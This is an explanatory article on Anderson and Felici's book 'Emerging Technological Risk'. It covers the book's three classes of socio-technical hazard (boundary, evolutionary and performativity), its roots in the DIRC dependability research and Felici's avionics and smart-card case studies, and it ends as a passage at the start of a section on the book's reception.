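# Emerging Technological Risk by Stuart Anderson and Massimo Felici

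## The book, its authors and the research behind it

*Emerging Technological Risk*, by Stuart Anderson and Massimo Felici, is an academic monograph that Springer published in January 2012. Anderson and Felici, computer scientists at the University of Edinburgh, argue that much of the risk of a new technology arises as organisations adopt it, use it to connect with one another and change in response to it, and they sort the resulting hazards into three classes. Springer presents the book as an extension of the classical methods for estimating risk. The book comes out of dependability research, a branch of computer science that studies whether people have good reason to rely on a computer system.

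### Four terms

A doctor's surgery sends repeat prescriptions by computer to a nearby pharmacy. The arrangement includes the software, the doctor who approves each prescription, the receptionist who takes calls about missing ones, the pharmacist who fills them and the agreement between the two businesses. Researchers call this a *socio-technical system*, meaning people, organisations and technology considered as one system because each affects how the others behave. If the software reduces approval to a single click, the doctor may read less closely, and the pharmacist may start telephoning about odd doses. Those calls are then part of how the system works, although no designer planned them. According to *A Socio-Technical Model for an Operational Risk Management System*, several writers trace the term to Eric Trist and Fred Emery, consultants at the Tavistock Institute in London in the 1960s.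 Trist and Emery held that an operation performs at its best only when its designers recognise how far its technical and social parts depend on each other.

*Dependability* is the degree to which reliance on a system is justified. It covers reliability (the prescription arrives), safety (it doesn't harm the patient) and security (no outsider can read or forge it). A system can have one of these properties without another. For example, a service that never loses a message may still deliver the wrong dose.

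A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. If the surgery's software fills in last year's dose unless somebody changes it, that is a hazard from the day the surgery starts using it, whether or not anyone ever takes a wrong dose.

*Risk*, in the classical engineering sense, is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 goes out with an out-of-date dose, and the pharmacist catches nine in ten of these errors. One prescription in 10,000 then reaches a patient with the wrong dose, and an engineer would combine that figure with a judgement of how badly the dose could hurt someone. If the surgery switches to a cheaper online pharmacy, whose staff have never met the patients and catch only half of the errors, one prescription in 2,000 reaches a patient with the wrong dose. The likelihood of harm is then five times higher, although the software has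 not changed.

An engineer could fairly reply that this calls for a new calculation, not a new theory of risk, but somebody has to know that the calculation is due. Staff at the surgery never saw how many errors the old pharmacist caught, and staff at the new pharmacy don't know that the surgery's safety depends on them. Anderson and Felici are interested in changes like these, which happen within and between organisations even though the technology may stay the same. Others have raised the same concern about purely technical assessment. Szerszynski writes in *Emerging technologies and risk* that new technologies rarely just deliver their promised benefits, but also change the world materially and socially in ways that are hard to predict.

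### Anderson and Felici

Anderson worked in the mathematical side of computer science before he turned to organisations. He joined Edinburgh in 1986 and became its professor of Dependable Systems in 2011. Much of his earlier work was in formal verification, using logic to prove that a design does what its specification requires. The examples in his *Curriculum Vitae* are all systems in which a fault could be very serious. With the software company Praxis, he and his group analysed a recovery protocol in an air traffic information system. They also analysed the failure of a key protocol in the control system for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. With British Rail, they developed a method for checking the safety of interlockings, the equipment that prevents signals and points from sending trains into each other's path.

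A proof of this kind can show that a design meets its specification, given certain assumptions about the surroundings, but not that the specification is right or that the people who use the system will behave as assumed. Anderson writes that modelling was always meant to control technical failure, and that it "quickly became obvious" how much also depended on the social and organisational setting. The setting affects which possible failures an organisation takes seriously. People in the organisation both cause failures and rescue systems from them. Many other failures begin when different specialists misunderstand one another while building, installing or running a system.

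The dates of Anderson's grants fit this account. In 1989 he won £241,343 for a project called "Mathematically Proven Safety Software". In 1992 he received a grant, funded jointly by a science research council and a social science research council, to study the social processes in the development of high-integrity computer systems. A project followed in 1993 on communication in safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By 2002 he was working on a project about how health services develop and use electronic patient records. He also continued his mathematical work, and in 2010 he was still publishing on how well software detects that another computer has crashed. His University of Edinburgh profile lists socio-technical systems and their resilience, the ability to keep working or to recover when something unexpected happens, among his particular interests.

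Felici came to Edinburgh from ENEA, the Italian national agency for new technologies, energy and environment, on a visit supported by a European research network. He stayed to write a doctorate with Anderson as principal supervisor, and then worked there as a research associate. He studied requirements evolution, the change over time in what a system is required to do. Engineers often treat such change as a nuisance that adds more cost the later it comes. Felici's *Observational Models of Requirements Evolution* (2004) treats it as evidence of how people and technology affect each other. He describes a requirement as a mapping between a problem that people in an organisation have and a solution that engineers can offer. Each solution changes the situation and exposes new problems, which lead to new requirements, so the history of the requirements records the effects in both directions.

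In the prescription example, the surgery might ask for a warning whenever the software reuses an old dose. The warning appears so often that doctors dismiss it unread. The surgery then asks for a warning only for dangerous drugs, and somebody has to decide which drugs those are. A reader of the three successive specifications could infer much of how the surgery works.

The thesis is based on two industrial cases, one in avionics and one in smart cards, and provides logical models for representing such histories. Its eighth chapter, the last before the conclusions, widens the subject from changes in software to changes in its architecture, then its requirements, the socio-technical system and finally the organisation. Felici concludes that the better engineers understand this evolution, the more dependable their systems will be. That is plausible, but two cases of changing requirements cannot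 establish it in general. The idea is also recognisably the start of the later book, whose third chapter is called "Technological Evolution".

Anderson and Felici had been writing together for more than a decade when the book appeared. Their first joint papers, on the avionics case, date from 2000. They also edited the 2002 and 2003 proceedings of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, reliability and security, each time with a third editor.

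### The Dependability Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration

Both men worked within a much larger programme, the Dependability Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration (DIRC), which brought together City, Edinburgh, Lancaster, Newcastle and York universities from July 2000 to June 2006. Anderson led the Edinburgh part. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded DIRC with £7,331,719 by Anderson's figures, of which £1.5 million went to Edinburgh. Times Higher Education reported a total of £6.8 million at the launch. The council chose five such collaborations from more than 120 proposals.

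DIRC's founders started from the premise that dependability is a property of a computing system together with the settings in which people buy, develop and use it, according to *INDEED*, the University of York's page for a successor project. Their definition of a "computer-based system", given in the Centre for Software Reliability's *DIRC* (2004), therefore includes the human users and the social context as well as the hardware and software. A team that accepts this definition cannot blame an accident on "user error" and call the system sound, because the user is part of the system.

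This work also needs expertise beyond computing, so DIRC recruited psychologists, sociologists and statisticians alongside the computer scientists. Michael Harrison, a computer scientist at York, gave Times Higher Education an example of what they wanted to understand. Air traffic controllers guide each aircraft individually when the sky is fairly empty, but when it is full, the pressure of work leads them to stack the aircraft instead. Software that suits the first method may hinder the second, and if a computer takes over some tasks without the operators' knowledge, they can become confused and enter the wrong commands. A test of the software alone, or of the controllers on a quiet day, could miss these problems.

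Donald MacKenzie and Robin Williams, two of DIRC's Edinburgh researchers, matter especially for the book because they study technology as a social activity. The University of Edinburgh's *Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration on Dependability* lists both as project members. Anderson dates the close working relationship to 1982, before he moved to the university. The first grant in his list with an openly social subject began in 1992 and paid for a comparison of how different industries arrive at technical standards. A sociologist studying a safety standard will also ask who sat on the committee and what each member needed the standard to permit, questions engineers can easily miss if they read it as a summary of the best technical knowledge.

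Anderson's colleagues also did ethnographic fieldwork under DIRC, watching health service staff at work over long periods to study how they use the categories in patient information systems. Williams wrote a chapter with Anderson and two others on how organisations configure their information systems, which they developed from a DIRC workshop paper.

MacKenzie had a deeper influence on the theory. He studied how the models economists build to describe financial markets come to shape them, and his cases included the crash of 1987 and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. When enough traders price options with the same formula, prices move towards what the formula predicts, an effect sociologists of finance call performativity. The idea is useful to a theory of technological risk because it shows how a tool that works well for each user can still make the whole group of users more alike,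 and so perhaps more fragile.

In *Social Connectivity*, the book's fourth chapter, Anderson and Felici call for a move from the micro level, how individuals behave with respect to technology, to the macro level, how societies and social groups do. MacKenzie wrote or edited, alone or with others, eight of the 31 works in the chapter's reference list, and two of those have "performativity" in their titles. The list also includes textbooks on safety-critical computing, but fewer of them. One of the book's three classes of hazard, the performativity hazard, very probably owes its name to MacKenzie. This idea from option pricing may not carry over to hospitals or control rooms, because market prices respond within seconds and a hospital has nothing comparable.

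### From article to book

Boundary, evolutionary and performativity hazards first appeared together in a journal three years after DIRC ended. *Classes of Socio-technical Hazards* (Anderson and Felici, 2009) sets out the three classes in 33 pages of *Risk Management*, with 85 references. Its subtitle, "Microscopic and Macroscopic Scales of Risk Analysis", makes the same distinction between individual and society as the later chapter.

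The article appeared in volume 11, issue 3-4 of *Risk Management* (2009), alongside papers from the same circle of researchers on accident analysis in the National Health Service, safety culture in air traffic management and responsibility in civil emergency planning. The emergency planning paper, by Ian Sommerville, Tim Storer and Russell Lock, is listed among the publications in the University of St Andrews' *Final Report* on INDEED, the project that followed DIRC from 2006 to 2010. Anderson led Edinburgh's share of INDEED. One of the project's four strands dealt with the difficulty of predicting how people adapt to computers, which is close to the subject of the article. The book therefore probably draws on both projects, although Springer places it in a series of books from DIRC alone.

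Anderson saw the book the same way as the publisher. In his CV, updated in late 2011, he describes a book with Felici on "Risk in Socio-technical systems" that Springer had accepted in principle, and he calls it "a major output of our work on the DIRC project". By the time Springer released the electronic edition on 3 January 2012, the title had changed, and its emphasis had moved from the kind of system to the emergence of risk. The hardcover followed two days later and a paperback in February 2014.

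The main text of Anderson and Felici (2012) runs to 186 pages and has four parts: "Introduction", "Risk Underpinnings", "Emerging Technological Risk" and "Conclusions". Its six chapters are, in order, "Risks, Technologies and Societies", "Unbounded Technology", "Technological Evolution", "Social Connectivity", "Hardening Social Links" and "Emerging Technological Risk". An annotated bibliography covers writing on technological risk from several disciplines.

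These titles reflect the article's plan. The second chapter's title suggests hazards that cross organisational boundaries, and the third's suggests hazards that come with evolution. The fourth and fifth chapters seem to share the performativity class, since the 2009 abstract already describes technology that "hardens social networks" and the fifth chapter's title repeats the image. If so, the class that owes most to sociology has two chapters, while the others have one each.

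Springer's description of the book follows the same order, covering first how technological risk crosses organisational boundaries, then how technologies develop as people resolve tensions between them and the social side of organisations, and finally how social behaviour and technology shape each other. Springer also says that Anderson and Felici explain the hazards through case studies and wrote for readers from a range of academic and professional backgrounds. It lists the book under safety and reliability, innovation management, system performance and the philosophy of technology.

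## How adopting a technology creates new hazards

Suppose ten hospitals in one region replace their separate patient record systems with a single shared one, so that a doctor in any of them can read what the others have written about a patient. The supplier has tested the software, and it meets its specification. This example is not from the book, but it is the sort of change Anderson and Felici write about, because it can create new hazards even if the software never fails.

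### Boundary hazards

A boundary hazard is one that technology carries from one organisation into another, beyond the reach of either one's controls. In their 2009 article, Anderson and Felici place the weakness at the boundary because a technology that connects organisations lets hazards spread between them, which strains each one's ability to maintain control and security. The book's definition, which Sujan and Felici (2012) quote in *Combining Failure Mode and Functional Resonance Analyses in Healthcare Settings*, adds that responsibilities shift across the boundary and that people on either side of a division of labour come to mistrust each other.

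Suppose nurses at one of the ten hospitals leave the allergy box blank until someone has asked the patient. At another hospital, a blank box means that the patient has no allergies. Both conventions were safe while only each hospital's own staff read its records. Then a patient who is allergic to penicillin moves from the first hospital to the second, where a doctor sees the blank box and prescribes penicillin. Before the change, no record would have come with the patient, so the doctor would have asked about allergies. Now each hospital assumes the other has asked. After a few such errors, the doctors stop trusting records from elsewhere, and one of them ignores a correct warning.

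A test of the software would find nothing wrong, because it displays exactly what the nurse entered. Inspecting either hospital alone would also find nothing wrong, so someone has to compare the two. Sujan and Felici trace boundary hazards to differences like this between groups with their own working habits, which technology integration projects often override.

The hazard can exist before anything has gone wrong. Greenwood and Sommerville (2011), in *Responsibility Modelling for the Sociotechnical Risk Analysis of Coalitions of Systems*, studied a British company of about 30 people that ran a monitoring system for a small oil and gas firm in the North Sea. The company was considering moving the system from its own servers to Amazon's cloud service. It would still have to answer every support call promptly, but its support manager would depend on Amazon's staff and the customer's internet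 provider, neither of which he could direct. Greenwood and Sommerville identified 14 risks in the move, some of which involved no machine fault. For example, Amazon might change its prices or withdraw a service on which the company had already built a product, and testing Amazon's servers would not have revealed either risk. Greenwood and Sommerville don't use the term "boundary hazard", but the case closely fits the definition.

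### Evolutionary hazards

An evolutionary hazard arises because nobody controls how people come to use a technology in new social and commercial settings. The shared record system might have a comments box for patients' preferences, such as a bed by the window. The system has no way for nurses on one shift to leave a message for the next, so they start typing messages in the comments box. This works, and the habit spreads until most wards rely on it for instructions such as "no food after midnight". The supplier, unaware of this, releases an update that moves the comments to a second screen. A nurse misses an instruction, and a patient eats shortly before an operation, which makes the anaesthetic dangerous.

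An engineer who assessed the comments box before installation would have correctly judged it harmless for its intended use. Many industries require a new safety assessment when someone changes a system, but the nurses changed nothing that would trigger one. The supplier did change the system, but it could have assessed its update carefully without learning how the nurses had come to use the box.

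The nurses' workaround resolves one tension between the technology and the way the wards work, but creates another. Staff in small Scottish trials of home monitoring used a similar workaround, according to a paper in Hollnagel, Rigaud and Besnard's *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium* (2011). They tracked their conversations with patients in spreadsheets because the system had no good place for them, and such a workaround becomes more error-prone as patient numbers grow.

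The explanation of these hazards changed slightly between publications. The 2009 article attributes them to a lack of control over use, while Sujan and Felici later attribute them to a lack of understanding of how technology evolves. The explanation a hospital accepts may affect how it responds when nurses leave messages in a comments box. If it thinks it lacks control, it may lock the box, and the nurses will probably leave their messages somewhere else. If it thinks it lacks understanding, it may send someone to watch a shift change and then ask the supplier for a proper message function. The later explanation therefore seems more useful, although a hospital that understands the problem may still be unable to get the supplier to act.

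### Performativity hazards

*Performativity* is the effect by which a model helps to bring about what it describes. The name comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out in the 1950s that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". Widespread use of a model can also cause harm. By October 1987 many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy, derived from option theory, of selling shares as prices fell. It could protect a single investor whose sales were too small to move the market. But when many investors followed it at once, their selling pushed prices down further, and the strategy then required them to sell more.

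Anderson and Felici apply the idea to communities that form around a technology. In the 2009 article, a performativity hazard arises when the links that groups make through a technology become fixed. The community becomes more uniform and, as a result, less resilient.

The ten hospitals' shared system could offer doctors a menu of 40 reasons for admitting a patient, from which they pick the closest match. Managers plan clinics from the totals for each reason, and after some years the hospitals come to sort and treat patients in those 40 groups. Meanwhile the ambulance service stops taking transfer requests by telephone, so a hospital that left the system would lose its transfers. The hospitals close their paper record rooms, and the staff who knew how to run a ward on paper retire. Each decision saves money, and together they make all ten hospitals dependent on the same system in the same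 way.

The loss of diversity can make it much more likely that all ten hospitals lose their records at once. Suppose that each of the ten separate systems has a 0.01 probability of failing on any given day, independently of the others. The expected number of hospitals without records is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the probability that all ten systems fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the shared system also has a 0.01 probability of failing, the expected number of hospitals without records is still 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, but the probability that all ten lose their records together rises to 0.01, or three or four days a year on average.

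| On any given day | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals without records | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital has no records | 0.096 | 0.01 |
| Chance that all ten have no records | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 |

Sharing one system cuts the number of days on which at least one hospital has no records from about 35 a year to fewer than four. But when all ten hospitals lose their records together, none can send urgent patients to a neighbour that still has them, as a hospital normally could, so ten simultaneous failures probably do more than ten times the harm of one. If harm grew with the square of the number of hospitals affected, the expected harm per day would be 0.109 units with separate systems and 1 unit with the shared system, about nine times as much. The square is only an assumption, and the shared system may also be better built.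 If it failed a tenth as often, its expected harm would be 0.1 units, slightly less than with separate systems.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is also far too low. If one in a hundred of each hospital's failures came from something that affects all ten at once, such as a regional power cut, the chance of losing every system on the same day would be about one in 10,000. Engineers call such events common-cause failures and have methods for estimating them, so the calculation needs no new class of hazard to account for the day of the failure. Performativity is useful for explaining how the systems became uniform in the years before, as the hospitals gave up their alternatives one at a time. An engineer who examines only the finished system takes that uniformity as given.

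Losing alternatives also makes each failure worse. Closing the paper record rooms leaves staff with less to fall back on when the shared system fails, even though it does not affect how often that happens. Anderson, Felici and four colleagues took up this side of the theory in their 2011 symposium paper, *From Hazards To Resilience In Socio-Technical Healthcare Systems*, which considers how all three classes of hazard contribute to flexibility or brittleness when organisations respond to events.

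### Microscopic and macroscopic scales

For the ten hospitals, the 2009 article's microscopic scale would cover a nurse filling in a form, and its macroscopic scale would cover the whole region and the links between its hospitals. Assessing the same change at each scale can lead to different conclusions. A risk manager at any one hospital would calculate a failure probability of 0.01 both before and after the merger, and would correctly report that the hospital's system was no less reliable. The increase in risk appears only in a calculation that covers all ten. With the allergy box, by contrast, regional statistics might show a small rise in drug reactions, but nobody would find the cause without looking at how individual nurses use the box.

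The macroscopic analysis is easier to leave undone, because each hospital pays to assess its own risks and may have neither the duty nor the data to assess the region's risks. Identifying the macroscopic scale doesn't solve this problem. A regional health authority could do the analysis, but private companies that share a supplier may have no equivalent body.

### Rasmussen, STAMP and the IRGC

Rasmussen (1997) looked beyond the device before Anderson and Felici did. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, he asked whether the available models of accidents were adequate for a fast-changing society. His model has several levels, from government and regulators through company management to the people who do the hazardous work. People at every level are under pressure to save money and effort, and they adjust how they work until they unknowingly cross the limit of what is safe.

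This explains evolutionary hazards better than the 2009 definition does, because it includes a cause. Nurses type messages in the comments box because it saves them time, and an analyst who knows where staff are short of time can guess where the next workaround will appear. Rasmussen's levels fit boundary hazards less well because they run mainly from top to bottom. The ten hospitals are equals, and the trouble with the allergy box starts between two organisations that have no authority over each other.

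STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as problems of control. Greenwood and Sommerville summarise its premise as the idea that risks arise when nobody properly detects and controls what a system does. They note that analysts have applied it to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada. An analyst using STAMP would ask who is responsible for ensuring that a blank allergy box means the same thing everywhere, and how that person would find out that it doesn't. Much of what Anderson and Felici say about boundary hazards can be described as missing controls of this kind. Performativity hazards are harder to describe this way because the region can lose its alternatives even when each hospital is under good control, though a defender of STAMP could answer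 that the region needs a controller too.

*The Emergence of Risks*, by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), lists twelve factors that contribute to new risks of any kind, and "technological advances" is only one of them. Others come close to parts of Anderson and Felici's scheme. "Information asymmetries" would cover the allergy box, and "positive feedback" and "social dynamics" would cover much of how the ten hospitals become alike. The IRGC's list is better for checking whether an analyst has forgotten something, while Anderson and Felici's three classes give more detail on how harm spreads once an organisation has adopted a technology.

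### Overlaps, gaps and probabilities

The three classes overlap. If nurses at one hospital use the comments box for messages and a patient moves to a hospital where nobody reads it, this is both an evolutionary and a boundary hazard. Some definitions increase the overlap. Sujan and Felici describe performativity hazards as characterising "the interplay between technology and social behaviour", which would cover almost every example in this section, and Springer's description of the book is about as broad. The narrower definition from 2009, which requires a loss of diversity, is better to work with because an analyst can check it by counting the alternatives that remain.

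Sujan and Felici's own use of the category suggests that boundary hazards are a broad class too. They put every weakness they found in one emergency care study into it. The study was about handovers between ambulance crews and hospital staff, so boundary hazards were likely to dominate. But the weaknesses include failed calls caused by a poor mobile phone connection, which many engineers would regard as an ordinary equipment problem.

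Overlap between the classes matters little if an analyst uses them as questions to ask, and each class suggests its own remedy. The hospitals can deal with a boundary hazard by agreeing on what a blank box means. An evolutionary hazard calls for regularly observing how staff use the system, and a performativity hazard calls for keeping an alternative in working order. A hazard that belongs to two classes may need two remedies. Overlap would matter much more if somebody compared the number of hazards in each class, because the numbers would depend on who did the sorting.

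The classes are not exhaustive either. A disk that wears out belongs to none of them, but Anderson and Felici can reasonably leave that problem to classical methods, which already deal with it, since Springer presents the book as work that "complements and extends classical approaches to risk". This answer is less convincing for two other items on the IRGC's list, "perverse incentives" and "malicious motives and acts". Suppose a criminal locks the shared record system and demands a ransom. The boundary class explains how the attack spreads from one hospital to the rest, and the performativity class explains why none of them has a working alternative. Neither explains why the criminal attacked or why the supplier had been saving money on security. Classical reliability methods don't either, since they generally treat failures as accidents, so an analyst who combined the two approaches would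 still need something from security engineering and economics.

An analyst can use the three classes to find hazards without estimating probabilities, which people at work may prefer. The emergency staff in Sujan and Felici's study were more comfortable discussing where their work varied than scoring the likelihood and severity of failures. Greenwood and Sommerville rate likelihood and severity only as low or high. They also give the analyst a procedure for asking, about each responsibility, what happens if someone meets it early, late, badly or not at all. The definitions of the three classes include no comparable steps, so two analysts could study the same hospitals and list quite different hazards.

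Finding a hazard is also easier than deciding what to do about it. The ten hospitals have to weigh about 35 days a year of small disruptions against three or four days on which the whole region has no records. Classification can't settle that choice. They need estimates of how often the shared system will fail and how much worse ten simultaneous failures are than one. The example supports the reply that the scheme complements classical methods. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ was wrong because it was calculated as if the hospitals' failures were independent, and more data on individual systems would not have corrected it. An analyst who had looked for performativity hazards would have questioned that assumption before calculating the figure.

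## What the case studies show

The ten hospitals are an invented example, and a theory about organisations needs evidence from real ones. Neither Springer's description of Anderson and Felici's book nor the abstract of its fourth chapter names the book's case studies. Their other publications contain field evidence from an avionics project, a smart card company and the health service. Felici published the avionics and smart card studies five years before the three classes of hazard first appeared together, so he cannot have designed them to test that classification.

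### Twenty-two releases of avionics software

Felici's thesis follows the software for one avionics system. It had to meet the strictest level of the aviation standard DO-178B, the level for software whose failure could cause a crash. A customer supplied general requirements for the system, and a supplier turned them into software requirements and wrote the code. The supplier had to trace every change for certification, which gave Felici an unusually full record.

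When engineers found a fault, they filed an anomaly report. If fixing it meant changing a requirement, the supplier assigned the change to a particular release. Some changes only reworded a sentence, while others followed a hardware modification or altered the range of values a variable could take. The supplier had also reused parts of a specification from an earlier project, and engineers had to change requirements that no longer applied.

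Reuse of this kind comes close to an evolutionary hazard, because it brings old assumptions into a new setting. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its horizontal speed exceeded the largest value that software reused from Ariane 4 could store. The software had worked on Ariane 4 because that rocket was slower. The avionics engineers, by contrast, caught their mismatches on paper.

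Felici's record covers 22 releases of the specification, which consisted of eight documents, one for each function of the software. The number of requirements grew over the releases as engineers split vague requirements into smaller, more precise ones, discovered new ones, and learned from design and testing.

To measure how settled the requirements were, he first adapted an index from an engineering standard. It subtracts the number of changes in the current release from the total number of requirements, then divides by that total. With 500 requirements and 50 changes, the index is (500 − 50) / 500 = 0.9. It ignores earlier releases, so a specification that has changed heavily can look finished after one release with few changes. He and Anderson therefore proposed two alternatives. Their stability index subtracts all changes since the first release, and their historical index subtracts the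 average number of changes per release.

Suppose a specification has 500 requirements in each of twelve releases. Engineers make 50 changes in each of the first ten, 250 in the eleventh and none in the twelfth.

| Index | Release 10 | Release 11 | Release 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity index (changes in this release) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Stability index (all changes so far) | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
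| Historical index (average changes per release) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In the avionics project, the average number of changes per release rose over time. The stability index fell in a straight line. Some fall was inevitable because every change, even adding a requirement, lowers this index while it is above zero, but the fall would have slowed if the specification had been settling down. The historical index dipped at each major release and recovered over the releases that followed.

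The eight functions, which Felici labels F1 to F8, changed by very different amounts, which the totals don't show. F1, which describes the hardware architecture, changed very little, and only in an early release. By the 22nd release, F5 and F6 had negative stability indexes, which means that each had undergone more changes than it had requirements. Functions that changed a lot in early releases seemed to change less in later ones, while those that changed little at first seemed to change more later. A safety manager who chose which functions to watch based on the first half of the record might well have picked the wrong ones.

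Some faults led to changes in more than one function. Felici counted the anomaly reports that each pair of functions shared and used the count to measure how much they depended on each other. F4 and F5 shared six reports, and F4 and F8 shared five. Even F1, the most stable function, shared reports with at least four others. An engineer who reviewed one function alone would have missed these connections. Felici points out that the count leaves out timing, even though engineers may make a change several releases after the one it depends on.

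He also looked for phases, meaning runs of at least three consecutive changes of the same type. Across the whole project he found four main phases, which matched four major releases and consisted mostly of new requirements. The last phase took up the final tenth of the sequence, so engineers were still adding requirements when the record ended. In function F8, engineers first added requirements and later deleted incorrect ones, but functions F2 and F4 had no clear period of deletion.

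This evidence bears only indirectly on evolutionary hazards. The supplier controlled its requirements far more tightly than any hospital controls a comments box, but the requirements kept changing to the end. Strict control evidently doesn't stop a technology from changing, though it can make the changes visible. In the hospital, no anomaly report recorded that nurses were using the comments box to leave each other messages.

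But Felici measured changes during development, not how pilots and airlines came to use the finished system, and he did not compare the changes with failures in service. Many of the changes presumably made the system safer, since they began with a problem somebody had noticed. Better testers would file more reports, which would make a project look less stable. The indexes also give a reworded sentence the same weight as a new safety limit. A falling index could therefore mean that the system was becoming safer or more dangerous.

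Felici's remarks on record keeping may be more useful to someone looking for evolutionary hazards. He warns that people stop recording changes when a deadline approaches. A plain list of changes can also satisfy a certification authority while giving the engineers no feedback. Local habits affect the numbers too. A company that always deletes and rewrites requirements will report many more additions and deletions than one that amends them.

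### A smart card company

Felici's second case is closer to the later theory but offers much less evidence. He interviewed staff and inspected project documents at a company that produced smart cards, the kind found in bank cards and mobile phones. The company kept a list of issues for each project, and many of the entries concerned the organisation as much as the technology. One was about who would support a system once it had gone live. Another was a warning that only two staff had experience with the server's operating system and that neither was on call. The same entry included the question of whether the system could be out of action from Friday evening until Monday morning, and a note that a major hardware failure could take two or three days to fix.

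Testing the server would not have revealed any of this. The remedy was also organisational. In its change log, the company called for a procedure for handling out-of-hours support calls. The gaps lay between departments rather than separate businesses, so they only loosely match the definition of a boundary hazard. But they resemble the problem of the support manager who would have had to rely on Amazon's staff.

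Felici also gave a questionnaire of 152 questions to two project managers and the software development manager. The software manager was less confident in how the company handled requirements. Their widest disagreements included how the company dealt with changing requirements and where one system ended and the next began. Felici attributes this to the company's formal procedures, which worked well for the general requirements that project managers saw but gave little help with the underlying software. Project managers estimated the work a change would take in working days, while the software team counted tasks such as coding and testing.

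Three people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the scoring is also a problem. Answers ran from 1 for "very low" to 5 for "very high", but "unknown" and "not applicable" both scored 0. If a manager answered "high", worth 4, to half of a group of questions and "not applicable" to the rest, the average would be 2, the score for "low". Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore only reflect which questions applied to each person.

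### Health care

The 2011 symposium paper *From Hazards To Resilience In Socio-Technical Healthcare Systems* applies the three classes to health care. Catalogues list its first author as Siri Andersen, probably in error for Stuart Anderson. Siri Andersen co-wrote the preceding paper in the volume, on blowouts at oil and gas wells, and the healthcare paper's abstract refers to the research that identified the three classes as "our earlier work". The other five authors are P. Fairbrother, Felici, J. Hanley, B. McKinstry and J. Ure.

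The paper examines whether organisations are flexible or brittle when they respond to events. A flexible ward can change how it works when a system fails or a patient's needs don't fit the form, while a brittle one copes only with what its designers expected.

The same feature can make a ward flexible in one respect and brittle in another, so it is hard to treat a hazard as simply a fault to remove. In the Scottish home monitoring trials, the spreadsheets that staff kept were a flexible response that worked while there were few patients. Banning them early would have removed a future hazard, but also the tool staff were using to keep the service going.

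The healthcare paper uses health care to illustrate the three classes, which its authors had already settled on. This is a reasonable way to explain an idea but a weak test of it, because authors naturally choose examples that fit.

Anderson writes that DIRC's fieldwork on patient information systems had "already changed practices" in Lothian, the region around Edinburgh. He doesn't say which practices changed or what the researchers found, so this is evidence that the fieldwork was useful locally, but not that it uncovered any particular kind of hazard. His group also designed a training tool for mammographers, who read breast X-rays, based on detailed observation of their work.

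### Mechanisms, frequency and hindsight

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The avionics record shows that a single fault can require changes in several functions, even where engineers have deliberately separated them. An organisation can also be close to launching a system without having settled who will look after it, as the smart card company's list shows. Neither case shows how often these problems occur. Felici expects other projects to show different patterns of change, and a company that opens its records to a researcher may be better run than most.

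The evidence for performativity hazards has a different weakness, because it comes mainly from finance and from episodes that ended badly. Anderson and Felici cite MacKenzie's studies of the 1987 crash and of Long-Term Capital Management, which lost most of its capital in 1998. MacKenzie argues that other traders had imitated the fund's positions, so when some of them had to sell, prices moved against all of them. His account is detailed and makes the mechanism believable. But researchers have little reason to study a fund whose imitators did no harm, and without such studies nobody can tell how often imitation leads to collapse.

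Choosing cases after a failure can also make an ordinary condition look like a cause. Suppose investigators find unofficial workarounds in nine of ten hospitals that have had a serious records error. The workarounds may look dangerous, but if 90 of 100 hospitals without such an error also have them, they do not help to predict the error. The avionics study largely avoids this bias because Felici followed the whole history of a project rather than working back from an accident, though this also meant he had no accidents to explain.

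### A prospective test

In a fair test, analysts would name hazards before anyone knew the outcome. Felici could have run an easy version with his own data, by using the anomaly reports from the first 11 releases to predict which functions would change together in the last 11 and then comparing the predictions with the record. This would have tested whether the dependencies between functions last, but not whether they lead to harm.

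In their study of a company's move to Amazon's cloud, Greenwood and Sommerville listed 14 risks while the company was still deciding. That is the right timing for a test, but it would also need somebody to return later and check which risks had occurred.

A larger version could follow 40 hospitals that are about to join shared record systems. Two teams would independently assess each hospital before the change. One would use a standard method, such as listing the ways each step of the work could fail. The other would use the same method together with the three classes. Both teams would have the same number of hours and could name at most 20 hazards, since a longer list would score more hits by luck. They would also have to say what would count as a hit, for example that nurses on at least one ward will be leaving instructions in the comments box within a year. For two years, observers who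 had not seen the lists would record incidents and near misses. The organisers could then compare how many of these each team had predicted, and how many of its predictions had not come true. At a few hospitals, another team could repeat the assessment with the three classes, to show whether different analysts find the same hazards.

The organisers could not ethically keep quiet about a hazard that might kill someone. But if they told the hospital and it acted, the incident would not happen and the prediction would look wrong. They could instead give the second team's lists to 20 of the hospitals, chosen at random, give the first team's lists to the other 20, and compare the harm in the two groups. This would measure whether the three classes help reduce harm, which matters more to a hospital than whether they predict incidents. Serious incidents are rare, though, so with 40 hospitals the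 comparison would probably have to rely on near misses.

Performativity hazards would be the hardest to test. Two years may be too short for a region to lose its alternatives. All the hospitals in a region share one system and would lose their records in the same failure, so 40 hospitals in four regions would provide only four observations. The organisers could instead measure the loss of resilience directly. Each year they could count the wards that still have staff able to work on paper, then run a planned drill without the electronic records and time how long each ward takes to resume safe work. If wards took longer each year while the system failed no more often, the region would be losing resilience in the way Anderson and Felici describe.

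## Reception and use in AI risk governance

*Emerging Technological Risk* seems to have attracted little notice. Springer's page for the book quotes a single review, which Piotr Cholda wrote for Computing Reviews in July 2012, and others are hard to find. Cholda distinguished it from the many books on risk engineering because Anderson and Felici "present the problem at a very high level" and discuss it thoroughly but qualitatively. That description fits their scheme, which comes without a procedure or numbers. Springer chose the extract, so it may omit criticisms he made. The clearest later use of the three classes is Felici's own, in the emergency care study with Sujan.

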